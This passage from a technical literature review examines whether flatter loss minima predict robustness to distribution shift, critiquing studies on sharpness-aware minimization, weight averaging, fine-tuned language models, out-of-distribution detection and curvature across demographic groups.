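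Glowacki then smeared the inputs by adding random errors to each particle's momentum across the beam. The flatter model lost less performance over the whole range of errors. It also did better when a different particle replaced the W boson, on a score where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. With Z bosons, which are similar to W bosons, the flatter model scored 0.943 and the other model 0.936. With top quarks, which are very different, the flatter model scored 0.532 and the other 0.418, so even the flatter model was barely better than guessing.

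These results fit the flat-minima argument, but they compare only two ways of training. Glowacki ran three seeds of each but used only one model from each for the Hessian and the smearing test. With two models, $\tau$ is always 1 or −1. The penalty also explains the result more directly, because it trained the model to ignore the changes that a boost makes to the particles' momenta.

*From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 systems that detect synthetic speech. Sharpness correlated with the error rate on six datasets that differed from the training data in language, recording conditions or type of fake, with coefficients between 0.32 and 0.72. These are the best results for sharpness among the comparisons on shifted data.

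However, they measured sharpness on the shifted test data, not on the training data. A trained model is usually not at a minimum of the loss on new data, so worst-case sharpness with a small radius mainly measures slope there. Examples that the model gets wrong tend to have steep slopes, so a model with more errors will tend to look sharper. The measurement also requires labels for the new data, and anyone who has those can compute the error directly. The systems also had different architectures, and those built on large pretrained speech models were generally more accurate. In a separate test of two systems, the pretrained one was also consistently flatter.

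Two newer measures of sharpness correlate strongly with the gap between training and test performance, but neither result includes a distribution shift. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) reports a stronger correlation than older measures achieve across 1,152 models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports strong correlations for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on other tasks. Its measure has an adjustable parameter, and the paper reports the highest correlation among the settings, which makes the measure look better than it would if the parameter had to be fixed beforehand.

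### Large language models

Few studies compare sharpness with robustness across many large language models. The less compute-intensive measure from Kalra and colleagues makes it practical to estimate curvature in models with 7 billion parameters, but a correlation still requires dozens of trained models. The largest comparison uses fine-tuned models because fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining.

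O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four business tasks. They varied the learning rate and batch size and scored the 224 resulting models. They measured sharpness with the Fisher trace, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a token that the model itself samples. It equals the trace of the Hessian when the model fits the data well.

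Within each group of models that shared a base model and type of fine-tuning, those with lower validation loss did better on the tasks, with Spearman rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The Fisher trace had a weaker correlation in every group, and in one group it had the wrong sign. However, when O'Neill and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost the same loss, the flatter one did better in 57 to 77 percent of pairs, depending on the group, so flatness adds a little predictive information beyond the loss.

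Pooling models of different sizes can make the Fisher trace look more predictive than it is. Across nine base models, before any fine-tuning, the trace had a correlation of −0.90 with task quality. But larger models had both a lower trace per parameter and better scores. After adjusting for size, the correlation was only about −0.15.

Those comparisons tested models on the tasks they had trained on. The nearest thing to a distribution shift was IFEval, a test of general instruction-following unrelated to the fine-tuning tasks. Flatness was a better predictor here. For each of four tasks, one model was trained with the optimizer AdamW and one with Muon. Across these eight models, the Fisher trace correlated at −0.71 with the IFEval score, compared with −0.36 for the loss. For all four tasks, the Muon model was flatter and scored higher. But with only eight models, −0.71 just misses the usual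 threshold for statistical significance, and the choice of optimizer could explain both differences. Among models trained for different numbers of passes through the data, flatter ones also kept slightly more general ability but did worse on the task they were trained on.

Results from pretraining are also mixed. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained a small language model on molecules written as text and measured the Hessian trace at regular intervals. They then fine-tuned each saved model on 36 prediction tasks. The trace fell almost steadily during training, but performance levelled off or fluctuated, and the correlation between the two was positive for some tasks and negative for others. A single number per saved model could not have predicted such different trends across tasks.

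*Nexus* (2026) presents a pretraining method that improves performance on later tasks without lowering the pretraining loss. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the top eigenvalue at step 50,000 was 1.6 with this method and 8.3 with AdamW. But the method is also designed to bring the weights closer to the minima of the individual tasks, and the paper does not establish how much of the improvement comes from this and how much from lower sharpness.

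In a small test, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a four-layer GPT-2 to guess the country a name comes from. Augmentation raised relative flatness from 14 to 218 and test accuracy from 87.6 to 88.8 percent, as in their image experiments, but they did not test the model on shifted data. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, in which a penalty pushed small language models towards sharp solutions during fine-tuning. One model's accuracy rose to about 45 percent when the penalty was removed, nearly the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. However, Opazo shows that such a penalty can affect two models with identical predictions differently, so the effect is hard to attribute to flatness.

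### Differences in design that could reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers pool their models. Suppose one recipe produces three models with sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 30, 31 and 32 percent. Another produces three models with sharpness 11, 12 and 13 and errors of 20, 21 and 22 percent. Within each recipe, $\tau$ is 1. In the combined pool, the sharper model has the higher error in six pairs and the lower error in nine, so $\tau$ is −0.2. This is Simpson's paradox, which Mason-Williams and colleagues warn about. Similarly, in the 2023 comparison, flatter CIFAR-10 ResNets had lower ordinary test error when the augmentation settings were the same, but not when all the networks were pooled. Even within those settings, the pattern was unclear on corrupted images.

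The relationship between sharpness and robustness also depends on what makes the models in a pool differ. Augmentation and Glowacki's penalty both improved robustness, but augmentation made the image classifiers sharper, while the penalty made the jet classifier flatter. Both methods train a network to ignore certain changes in its input. The simplest explanation is that this training produces the robustness and changes the curvature as a side effect. For fine-tuned models, the cause may similarly be how much of the pretrained model remains. That could explain why sharper CLIP models did better on shifted images while flatter language models kept more of their general ability.

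Differences in logit scale can reverse the correlation between sharpness and error. For the 56 transformers trained from scratch, average-case sharpness at a radius of 0.1 had a correlation of −0.44 with ordinary test error when computed from raw logits and 0.44 when computed from normalised ones. For error on ImageNet-R, the correlations were −0.28 and 0.39. This may matter even more for language models, where Singh and colleagues found that training for flatness works mainly by changing the logits.

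A fairer test would therefore use models with the same training loss, compare them within each recipe, and measure sharpness only on the training data. The 1,152 models in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* meet the first condition, since all were trained to a cross-entropy of 0.01. Corrupted versions of both CIFAR test sets already exist, so testing whether the new measure also predicts robustness would require no further training.

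## Training for flatness: what happens to error on shifted data

Rankings of finished models can't show how deliberately making a model flatter would affect its error. Some training methods try to do this, so researchers can train the same network with and without one of them and compare the errors on shifted data. The comparison shows whether the method helps, but it is harder to show that lower sharpness is the reason, because all of these methods also change other things about training.

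### The SAM update

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization in 2021. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights $w$, whereas SAM tries to lower the highest loss within distance $\rho$ of them. Finding that worst point exactly would take a search at every step, so SAM approximates it with one extra gradient. Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derive the update. For each batch of training examples, the algorithm does the following:

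1. Compute the gradient $g$ at $w$.
2. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\tilde w = w + \rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient $\tilde g$ at $\tilde w$.
4. Go back to $w$ and take the usual optimizer step with $\tilde g$ in place of $g$. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the new weights are $w-\eta\tilde g$.

The second step uses a linear approximation of the loss, and the third leaves out the dependence of $\tilde w$ on $w$. Each update needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Curvature affects the update through $\tilde g$, which is approximately $g+\rho Hg/\|g\|$ for small $\rho$.

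At $(u,v)=(2, 0.6)$, the two-weight network with loss $(uv-1)^2$ has a loss of 0.04 and a gradient of $(0.24, 0.80)$. SAM's uphill step of length $\rho=0.1$ ends near $(2.03, 0.70)$, where the loss is 0.17 and the gradient is $(0.57, 1.67)$. With a learning rate of 0.01, SAM applies this second gradient to the original weights and moves them to $(1.994, 0.583)$, while ordinary gradient descent would move them to $(1.998, 0.592)$.

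Repeated SAM steps lead to a flatter minimum in this network. Close to the curve $uv=1$, the gradient at $\tilde w$ is approximately

$$c\,(v,u) + 2\rho^2\,(u,v),$$

where the sign of $c$ depends on which side of the curve the weights are on. Steps along $(v,u)$ carry the weights back and forth across the curve and, for a small learning rate, barely change $u^2-v^2$. The other term shrinks both weights and reduces $u^2-v^2$ by a fraction of about $4\eta\rho^2$ per step. The weights therefore drift towards $u=v=1$, the flattest minimum.

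However, this drift doesn't make the network more robust, because the network computes the same function at every point on the curve. When SAM improves accuracy on shifted data, it must have changed that function as well as the curvature.

### Weight averaging

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights that the optimizer passes through during training and uses the average as the final model, without an uphill step. In 2021, Junbum Cha and colleagues brought the search for flat minima to domain generalization with a version called SWAD. *Seeking Consistent Flat Minima for Better Domain Generalization via Refining Loss Landscapes* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SWAD as sampling the weights more densely than SWA and accounting for overfitting when choosing which ones to average.

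Weight averaging can lower the loss without lowering its curvature. Suppose one weight alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below its best value, and the loss has curvature 200 in that direction. The loss at both points is $\tfrac12\cdot200\cdot0.1^2=1$ above the minimum. Their average is exactly at the minimum, but the curvature is 200 at all three points. Li and colleagues cite a comparison on real networks in which SAM tended to lead to wider basins and SWA only helped locate the centre of one. An improvement from SWAD could therefore come from lower loss within the same basin.

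### Results on DomainBed

SAGE, the training method from Ballas and Diou, changes SAM's uphill move and its final update. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and its singular values measure how strong it is in different directions. If two of them are 10 and 0.1, SAM's uphill move goes a hundred times as far in the first direction as in the second. SAGE sets all the singular values to 1 and scales the move by the size of the weight matrix. It also adds random noise to the final update, with more noise when the training domains' gradients disagree.

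Ballas and Diou fine-tuned a CLIP image model on five DomainBed datasets and averaged three runs. The table gives accuracy in percent on the held-out domains. OfficeHome contains everyday objects in several visual styles, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

| Method | Addition to ordinary training | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Mean of five datasets |
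|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 84.1 | 56.1 | 75.5 |
| CORAL | Similar feature statistics across domains | 83.8 | 57.5 | 76.0 |
| SAM | Uphill step | 85.4 | 56.2 | 76.2 |
| Fish | Agreement between domain gradients | 85.0 | 58.0 | 76.3 |
| GGA | Search for weights where domain gradients agree | 85.7 | 58.8 | 77.1 |
| SAGE | Modified uphill step and noise | 87.1 | 61.1 | 78.9 |

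The printed mean for Fish is 75.0, but its five accuracies average 76.3.

SAM improves on ordinary training by only 0.7 points. Fish and GGA, which are designed to increase agreement between domains, not flatness, do as well as SAM or better. SAGE improves on ordinary training by much more, 3.4 points. But Ballas and Diou took the results for earlier methods from another paper, so differences in tuning could account for some of SAGE's advantage.

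Ballas and Diou also removed parts of SAGE one at a time on OfficeHome. Accuracy fell from 87.1 to 86.3 percent without the equalised singular values, to 86.6 without the scaling by weight size, and to 86.8 without the noise. Each change to the uphill step therefore contributed more than the noise, although the differences are small and come from one dataset. Muon, an optimizer that equalises the singular values of the ordinary update and has no uphill step, reached 85.5 percent, about the same as SAM. Some of SAGE's benefit could therefore come from treating directions more evenly. Ballas and Diou acknowledge that they have not shown that either part of SAGE reduces the term it targets in their formula for excess loss.

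Li and colleagues identify another limit of SAM on this kind of problem. A minimum that is flat on the training domains can still have high loss on a new domain. Their method repeatedly holds out one part of the training domains, measures how much its loss landscape differs from that of the rest, and trains a second network to produce softened labels that reduce the difference. Averaged over five datasets, it beat SAM by 2.6 percent with a ResNet-50 and 1.5 percent with a vision transformer. Softened labels also make a classifier less certain, which changes its curvature under cross-entropy, so it is hard to attribute this improvement to flatter solutions.

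### Eight versions of SAM

Schapiro and Zhao compared the original SAM and seven variants with Adam, a standard optimizer. They trained each network on one distribution and tested it on another without further training. The four shifts were a 60-degree rotation of handwritten digits, a constant added to every pixel of the digits, forest plots at different distances from water, and school portraits from later decades. The table gives test accuracy in percent for Adam, SAM and the two variants with the highest means.

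| Method | Rotated digits | Brighter digits | Forest plots | Portraits | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 25.3 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 86.4 | 66.6 |
| SAM | 26.1 | 93.9 | 72.3 | 87.8 | 70.0 |
| FisherSAM | 27.2 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 88.7 | 71.4 |
| FriendlySAM | 26.8 | 95.6 | 73.6 | 90.8 | 71.7 |

FisherSAM rescales the uphill move using squared gradients. FriendlySAM removes the part of the move that points along the average gradient over the full dataset, leaving the part specific to the current batch.

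Schapiro and Zhao report average gains over Adam of 4.76 percent for SAM and 8.01 percent for the strongest variants. These are relative gains, equal to 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. The larger figure uses whichever variant was most accurate on each dataset's shifted data, but an engineer would have to choose a variant before seeing those results. FriendlySAM, the best single variant across the datasets, gained 5.1 points.

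About two-thirds of SAM's total gain comes from the brighter digits, where Adam's accuracy also varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. SAM's average gain on the other three datasets is 1.6 points. None of the methods performed well on the rotated digits.

Even these gains are hard to attribute to SAM's uphill step, because the learning rates also differed. Schapiro and Zhao used 0.01 for the SAM runs and 0.001 for Adam, and the learning rate can itself change both sharpness and accuracy. Tuning Adam's learning rate separately would make the baseline fairer.

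In a second experiment, Schapiro and Zhao gave the networks unlabelled data from between the two distributions, such as digits at intermediate angles. The network labelled each intermediate set itself and then trained on those labels. With 50 intermediate sets, accuracy on the rotated digits rose from 25.3 to 93.8 percent with Adam and reached 94.5 percent with SAM. The intermediate data helped far more than the choice of optimizer. They also derived an error bound for SAM in this setting, but it was asymptotically no better than the existing bound for self-training.

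### Fine-tuned vision-language models

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet with a method called GRACE, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices, called adapters, that are added to them. During training, GRACE shifts the adapter weights in a direction that raises the loss, much as SAM does. It also penalises differences between the features of the original image, the features of the image after a tiny change chosen to cause an error, and the features of the original image computed with the shifted weights.

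The table compares GRACE with ordinary fine-tuning and two other methods. WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, and TeCoA trains on images altered to make the model misclassify them. The third column gives average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and the last column gives it on ImageNet-A and a related set of difficult photographs.

| Method | Top eigenvalue, relative to GRACE | Three shifted sets (%) | Difficult photographs (%) |
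|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.2 | 56.0 | 25.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 2.1 | 56.1 | 36.2 |
| TeCoA | 1.1 | 37.2 | 7.5 |
| GRACE | 1.0 | 54.4 | 22.7 |

The two flatter models are less accurate on both kinds of shifted data. GRACE's main advantage is on deliberately altered ImageNet photographs, where it is 25.4 percent accurate, compared with zero for ordinary fine-tuning.

Chopra and colleagues report an average of 57.0 percent on shifted data for GRACE and 56.6 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Half of that average comes from eight other datasets, including cars, flowers and pets, on which the original CLIP model already does well. GRACE helps preserve those abilities, but it does worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the three shifted versions of ImageNet.

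The eigenvalues are also not strictly comparable, because they describe different sets of weights. According to the supplement to *The Geometry of Robustness*, they come from the Hessian over the trainable weights. GRACE trains only the adapters, while ordinary fine-tuning trains the whole model.

The next comparison shows what the parts of GRACE contribute, using the average that includes the eight other datasets. "Altered images" is the average accuracy on data with deliberately harmful changes and on difficult natural photographs.

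| Version | Shifted data (%) | Altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters only | 55.0 | 8.2 |
| Feature penalty added | 56.5 | 8.6 |
| Uphill weight moves added, same for every layer | 53.0 | 17.2 |
| Uphill weight moves added, adjusted by layer | 54.0 | 22.2 |
| Complete GRACE | 57.0 | 22.4 |

Used alone, the flatness component lowers accuracy on shifted data, while the feature penalty raises it. Adding layer-adjusted weight perturbations to the feature penalty raises accuracy by another half a point. The flatness component also trains on adversarial images, which could explain why it lowers accuracy when used alone, since TeCoA trains on them too and does badly on shifted data.

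Chopra and colleagues adjust the weight moves by layer because curvature is uneven within CLIP. They estimated the trace of each layer's Hessian with 750 random vectors and divided it by the number of weights in the layer. In three CLIP models of different sizes, this average curvature per weight varied more than tenfold across layers. A single radius for the whole model can therefore be too large for some layers and too small for others. GRACE allows the most complex weight moves in the sharpest fifth of the layers and few or none in the flattest fifth. However, the variation in curvature might partly reflect the scale of the weights.

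The supplement also presents weight changes as a substitute for unseen shifts in the data. On average, a weight change that increased the loss displaced the model's features by 6.9 units, and a real data shift displaced them by 6.6. But displacements of similar size can point in different directions. GRACE was also less accurate when it used weight changes without the feature penalty, which is a further reason to doubt that training against weight changes reliably protects against data shifts.

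### Language models

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applied SAM to language models trained with reinforcement learning. During training, the model writes several answers to each problem and receives a reward for each correct one. This training can make the model repeat its most likely solutions and lose rarer correct ones. Flat-RLVR uses a SAM update every tenth step, with several adjustments to keep training stable.

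Kim and colleagues trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on others that they describe as in-domain. They trained and tested their programming model on parts of the same dataset, so neither experiment tests distribution shift. On mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 67.3 percent of problems at least once in 256 attempts, up from 64.8 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly, from 15.6 to 15.2 percent.

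Random noise in the weights raised the loss by 0.060 after Flat-RLVR and by 0.443 after ordinary reinforcement learning, so Flat-RLVR produced a flatter model by this measure. But in a separate test, periodic SAM updates without Flat-RLVR's other adjustments cut single-attempt accuracy from 15.2 to 9.8 percent. Those adjustments therefore matter a lot, and the improvement from Flat-RLVR can't be attributed to flatness alone.

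### The feature-balancing account

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, offer another explanation for SAM's gains. Ordinary training tends to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label and to learn other useful features poorly. This leaves the model with little else to predict from if a shift breaks the link between the simple feature and the label. They argue that SAM slows the learning of features the network has already learned well, so the network learns the others better.

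They tested this on synthetic data with an easy feature and a hard one, each sufficient to determine the label. A straight line separates the two classes by the easy feature, while the hard feature places them on two spirals. The network computes one number from each feature, $\Phi_e$ and $\Phi_h$, and adds them using weights $v_e$ and $v_h$. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1, the gradient for the rest of the network, apart from its sign, is

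$$\lambda\left(v_e\nabla\Phi_e+v_h\nabla\Phi_h\right),\qquad
\lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y(v_e\Phi_e+v_h\Phi_h)}} .$$

The factor $\lambda$ determines how much the example counts in the update. It is close to zero when the network is confidently right.

Springer and colleagues used a simplified SAM whose uphill move changes only $v_e$ and $v_h$. Suppose both weights are 1, and an example with label 1 has $\Phi_e=3$ and $\Phi_h=1$. An uphill move of length 0.5 lowers $v_e$ to 0.53 and $v_h$ to 0.84, because the easy feature contributes more to the correct answer. This raises $\lambda$ from 0.018 to 0.082, so the example counts about 4.5 times as much. The move also gives the hard feature's gradient 1.6 times the weight of the easy feature's, up from equal weight.

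To test whether these changes cause the improvement, they trained networks without an uphill move and set the ratio of $v_h$ to $v_e$ by hand in $\lambda$, in the sum of gradients, or in both. Each change alone made the network learn the spirals better, and both together matched simplified SAM. Reweighting examples and features is therefore enough to reproduce SAM's benefit in this setting, though the hand-set ratios may also have made the networks flatter.

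They then tested image classifiers by freezing each trained network and fitting a new last layer to predict one of two features. The features were uncorrelated in the data used to fit this layer, so its error measures how well the network represents each one. The table gives errors in percent.

| Dataset | Feature | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour (easy) | 10.9 | 8.7 |
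| CelebA | Gender (hard) | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird (easy) | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Waterbirds | Background (hard) | 21.8 | 19.7 |

SAM improved every feature, but the Waterbirds result does not fit the balancing account well. The error fell by a third for the easy feature and by only a tenth for the hard one. This looks more like a general improvement in the features than a shift towards learning the hard one.

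The hard features are also the ones these classifiers should ignore. For example, a better representation of gender does not by itself help a hair-colour classifier recognise blond men. The improvements in hair colour and bird type are more relevant, but they required a new last layer trained on balanced data, so they do not show that the original classifier would do better after a shift.

Springer and colleagues also found that on CelebA and Waterbirds, SAM's uphill step made examples contribute more equally to the updates. They could not verify the change in the features' relative learning rates on these datasets, because ordinary networks do not keep the features separate.

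### Testing whether flatness causes the improvement

Suppose a training method changes sharpness by $\Delta S$ and error on shifted data by $\Delta E$. In the simplest linear model,

$$\Delta E=b\,\Delta S+c,$$

where $b$ is the effect of sharpness and $c$ is the combined effect of everything else that the method changes. Training with and without the method gives $\Delta E$. Measuring sharpness also gives $\Delta S$, but that still leaves one equation with two unknowns. If sharpness halves and error falls by 3 points, lower sharpness could explain all of the improvement or none of it.

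A proper test would compare the sharpness of models trained with and without the method, measured on the same training examples and over the same set of weights. For fine-tuning, it would also measure the sharpness of the starting model. The models should have the same training loss, because under cross-entropy a classifier can look flatter just by becoming more confident.

The test also needs a control that changes only sharpness. Rescaling the layers does this for plain sharpness and leaves error on shifted data unchanged, so plain sharpness cannot be the cause of the improvement. Adaptive sharpness needs a different control.

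The best available control may be to reach the same adaptive sharpness in different ways. Researchers could train one network with SAM, one with a direct penalty on curvature, and one with Springer and colleagues' reweighting but without SAM's uphill step. Networks with equal sharpness should have similar error on shifted data if flatness explains the improvement. If feature balancing explains it, the reweighted network should match the SAM network's error even when it is no flatter than an ordinary network.

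The table compares the main results of each study with this standard.

| Study | Tests shifted data | Compares sharpness with and without the method | Matches training loss | Changes sharpness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schapiro and Zhao | Yes | No | No | No |
| Springer and colleagues | With a retrained last layer | No | No | No |
| Ballas and Diou | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chopra and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but over different weights | No | No |
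| Kim and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |

None of these studies shows that lower sharpness causes the gains on shifted data. Springer and colleagues come closest to isolating a cause, but they trace the gains to the reweighting rather than to lower sharpness, and only in a synthetic problem. SAM can also help without lowering sharpness. The CIFAR-10 networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained with it were both sharper and more accurate on corrupted images.

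## Measuring curvature on different data within one model

Separately trained networks are hard to compare because they differ in weight scale, training loss and much else besides sharpness. Researchers can remove most of these differences by keeping one network's weights fixed and computing the Hessian on different sets of examples. They can then check whether the loss curves more sharply on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, or on one demographic group than on another.

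Holding the weights fixed doesn't completely remove the rescaling problem. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one responding only to the first group and the other only to the second, and all the weights are 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change any predictions. But the Gauss–Newton part of the first group's curvature rises about fiftyfold, while the second group's curvature stays the same. Groups in real networks share most of their features, so the effect is probably much smaller, but the ratio between two groups' curvatures still depends partly on how the weights are scaled.

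### Images from outside the training classes

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed the Hessian of image classifiers on out-of-distribution images, which they define as images from datasets that share no classes with the training data. "Near" datasets contain images of other everyday objects, and "far" datasets contain images of digits, textures or scenes.

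For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the top eigenvalue was on average 2.2 times as high on near data as on CIFAR-100 itself, and 7.4 times as high on far data. For CIFAR-10, the factors were 6.1 and 16.9. The table gives the CIFAR-100 network's results for each dataset.

| Images | Kind | Top eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 317 | 10,578 |
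| CIFAR-10 | Near | 595 | 24,214 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Near | 769 | 26,680 |
| Scenes | Far | 845 | 25,003 |
| Textures | Far | 937 | 29,687 |
| Handwritten digits | Far | 2,843 | 22,292 |
| House numbers | Far | 4,766 | 27,152 |

All six unfamiliar datasets have higher curvature than CIFAR-100 by both measures. The evidence that curvature keeps growing with the severity of the shift is weaker. The factor of 7.4 for far data comes mostly from the two digit datasets, and without them it falls to 2.8, not much higher than the 2.2 for near data. The trace barely differs between near and far data, and it is lower for handwritten digits than for either near dataset.

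The digits may stand out because they resemble one another. If many examples respond to the same change in the weights, their curvatures add up in one direction, which raises the top eigenvalue without raising the trace. The top eigenvalue makes up 13 to 18 percent of the trace for the digits and about 3 percent for the other datasets. A high top eigenvalue can therefore be a sign that the new images are similar to one another as well as that they are unfamiliar.

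For two classifiers trained on ImageNet or a 200-class subset of it, the top eigenvalue was about 1.7 times as high on near data and about 3 times as high on far data. (The printed far average for the smaller version is lower because it leaves out iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs with the highest eigenvalue of the three far datasets.)

### Defining the loss without a correct label

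Cross-entropy requires a correct label, and a picture of a digit has none among the classes of CIFAR-100. If $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-z_y+\log\sum_i e^{z_i}.$$

Park and colleagues drop $-z_y$, leaving a term known as the energy, which can be computed without a label. Because $-z_y$ is linear in the logits, dropping it doesn't change the second derivatives with respect to the logits. These form the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. With two classes, this reduces to the factor $p(1-p)$ from the earlier bounds.

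Park and colleagues introduce the energy for a smaller matrix, the Hessian with respect to the features that enter the last layer. They compute the eigenvalues in the table from the Hessian over all the weights, but do not specify which loss or labels they used. That choice affects the top eigenvalue, because the logits curve as the weights change and the label determines how much each logit's curvature counts. It should not affect the trace, because the logit-curvature part adds nothing to the trace in a rectifier network. The finding that the trace more than doubles on unfamiliar data is therefore more reliable than the exact factors for the top eigenvalue.

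### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not predicting accuracy

Park and colleagues built a detector called FOLD from the feature Hessian. It flags an image as unfamiliar when the Hessian's trace is high. Large features produce large logits and a confident prediction, which makes the loss look flat even when the image is unfamiliar. FOLD therefore divides the features by a power of their length. The best power varied from about 1 for CIFAR-10 to about 0.2 for ImageNet.

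The usual score for a detector is the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. FOLD averaged 87.2 percent over four benchmarks. A much older method, which flags images whose most likely class has a low probability, averaged 84.4 percent. Most of this difference comes from the rescaled features. On CIFAR-10, FOLD scored 89.7 percent without rescaling and the older method scored 89.8. With full rescaling, they scored 92.5 and 92.0. Curvature thus adds little information beyond the classifier's confidence, as expected, since it is computed from $p$. FOLD's power was also chosen using a separate sample of unfamiliar images. When the power was chosen from familiar images alone, FOLD scored 86.2 percent, the same as the best of the earlier methods.

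Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar data would not predict a classifier's accuracy on that data. An object classifier gets every digit wrong because digits are not among its classes. In a covariate shift, such as a new hospital's darker X-rays, the classes stay the same and the classifier may still label most images correctly. A detector could correctly flag every X-ray as unfamiliar whether accuracy had fallen by 1 point or by 40.

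Park and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier with two classes and normally distributed features has a higher expected trace on unfamiliar data. The proof assumes that the new features are, on average, no further from the decision boundary than the old ones. If they are twice as far from it in the same direction, the expected trace is lower on the unfamiliar data. The theorem therefore covers unfamiliar inputs on which the classifier is unsure, but not those it misclassifies with high confidence.

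### Demographic groups in face photographs

Most measurements of curvature by demographic group use UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. White faces make up about 42 percent of the data, Black faces 19 percent, Asian and Indian faces 15 percent each, and a mixed category called Others 7 percent. Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict the ethnicity label. They computed the Hessian of each group's loss at the trained weights, then deleted the weights with the smallest absolute values and measured accuracy again.

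Groups with a higher top eigenvalue had lower accuracy, lay closer to the decision boundary and had larger gradients. Before pruning, the network was accurate on White faces and much less accurate on the Others group. As pruning increased, accuracy on the Others group dropped sharply, while accuracy on White faces held steady and even rose at the highest pruning rates. VGG-19, a larger network, showed the same pattern. Tran and colleagues normalised these quantities before plotting them, so the plots show how the groups rank but not how many times sharper the loss is for one group than for another. They also plotted accuracy after pruning, although their bound concerns loss.

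The network in this experiment predicts ethnicity, and the groups being compared are the same ethnic categories. If pruning makes the network predict "White" more often, its accuracy will rise on White faces and fall on all other groups. This could explain the rise in accuracy for White faces and part of the drop for Others. An experiment that compared ethnic groups on a different task, such as predicting age, would avoid the problem.

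Nelaturu and colleagues used the same ethnicity task to compare four types of GPU, and recorded the largest change in each group's loss relative to a reference GPU. The table gives their results for the largest and smallest groups in UTKFace, and for the corresponding groups in CelebA, where the network predicted both gender and hair colour. The UTKFace shares are from Tran and colleagues.

| Group | Share of data | Loss change between GPUs | Gradient length | Reported distance to boundary |
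|---|---|---|---|---|
| White faces, UTKFace | 42% | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Others, UTKFace | 7% | 0.122 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| Non-blond women, CelebA | 44% | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| Blond men, CelebA | 1% | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The small groups' losses changed 3.6 and 9.2 times as much as the large groups'. Their gradients were 21 and 125 times as long, so gradient length ranks the groups correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference. The Others group also had the highest top eigenvalue of the five UTKFace groups, although Nelaturu and colleagues plot the eigenvalues without listing them.

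The reported distances to the boundary are hard to interpret. The printed formula, $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, is largest when the network is most uncertain, so it measures closeness to the boundary. With five classes, it can't exceed 0.8, the value when all five are equally likely, yet the reported value for White faces is 0.875. With the four classes of CelebA, the limit is 0.75, yet the reported value for non-blond women is 0.91. The numbers would make sense if they were averages of $\sum_i p_i^2$, which rises with certainty. A value of 0.875 would then correspond to a probability of about 93 percent for the favoured class, and 0.67 to about 80 percent. This is a guess, but it fits the claim that the network is less certain about Others.

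The difference between groups also depended on the architecture. On UTKFace, the largest gap between two groups' sensitivity to hardware was 0.29 with a ResNet-34, compared with 0.14 with a ResNet-18 and 0.12 with a small convolutional network. Training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 15 or 20 did not change the overall pattern.

Neither study tested the networks on faces from a different source, such as photographs taken with another camera. The results therefore support a link between a group's curvature and its sensitivity to changes in the weights, but not to changes in the data.

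### Rare classes

In *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) studied groups whose shares do change between training and testing. They cut CIFAR-10's training set so that the most common class had 5,000 images and the rarest had 50, with the others in between. The test set had equal numbers of each class. The three rarest classes therefore made up about 2 percent of the training data and 30 percent of the test data, which is a subpopulation shift.

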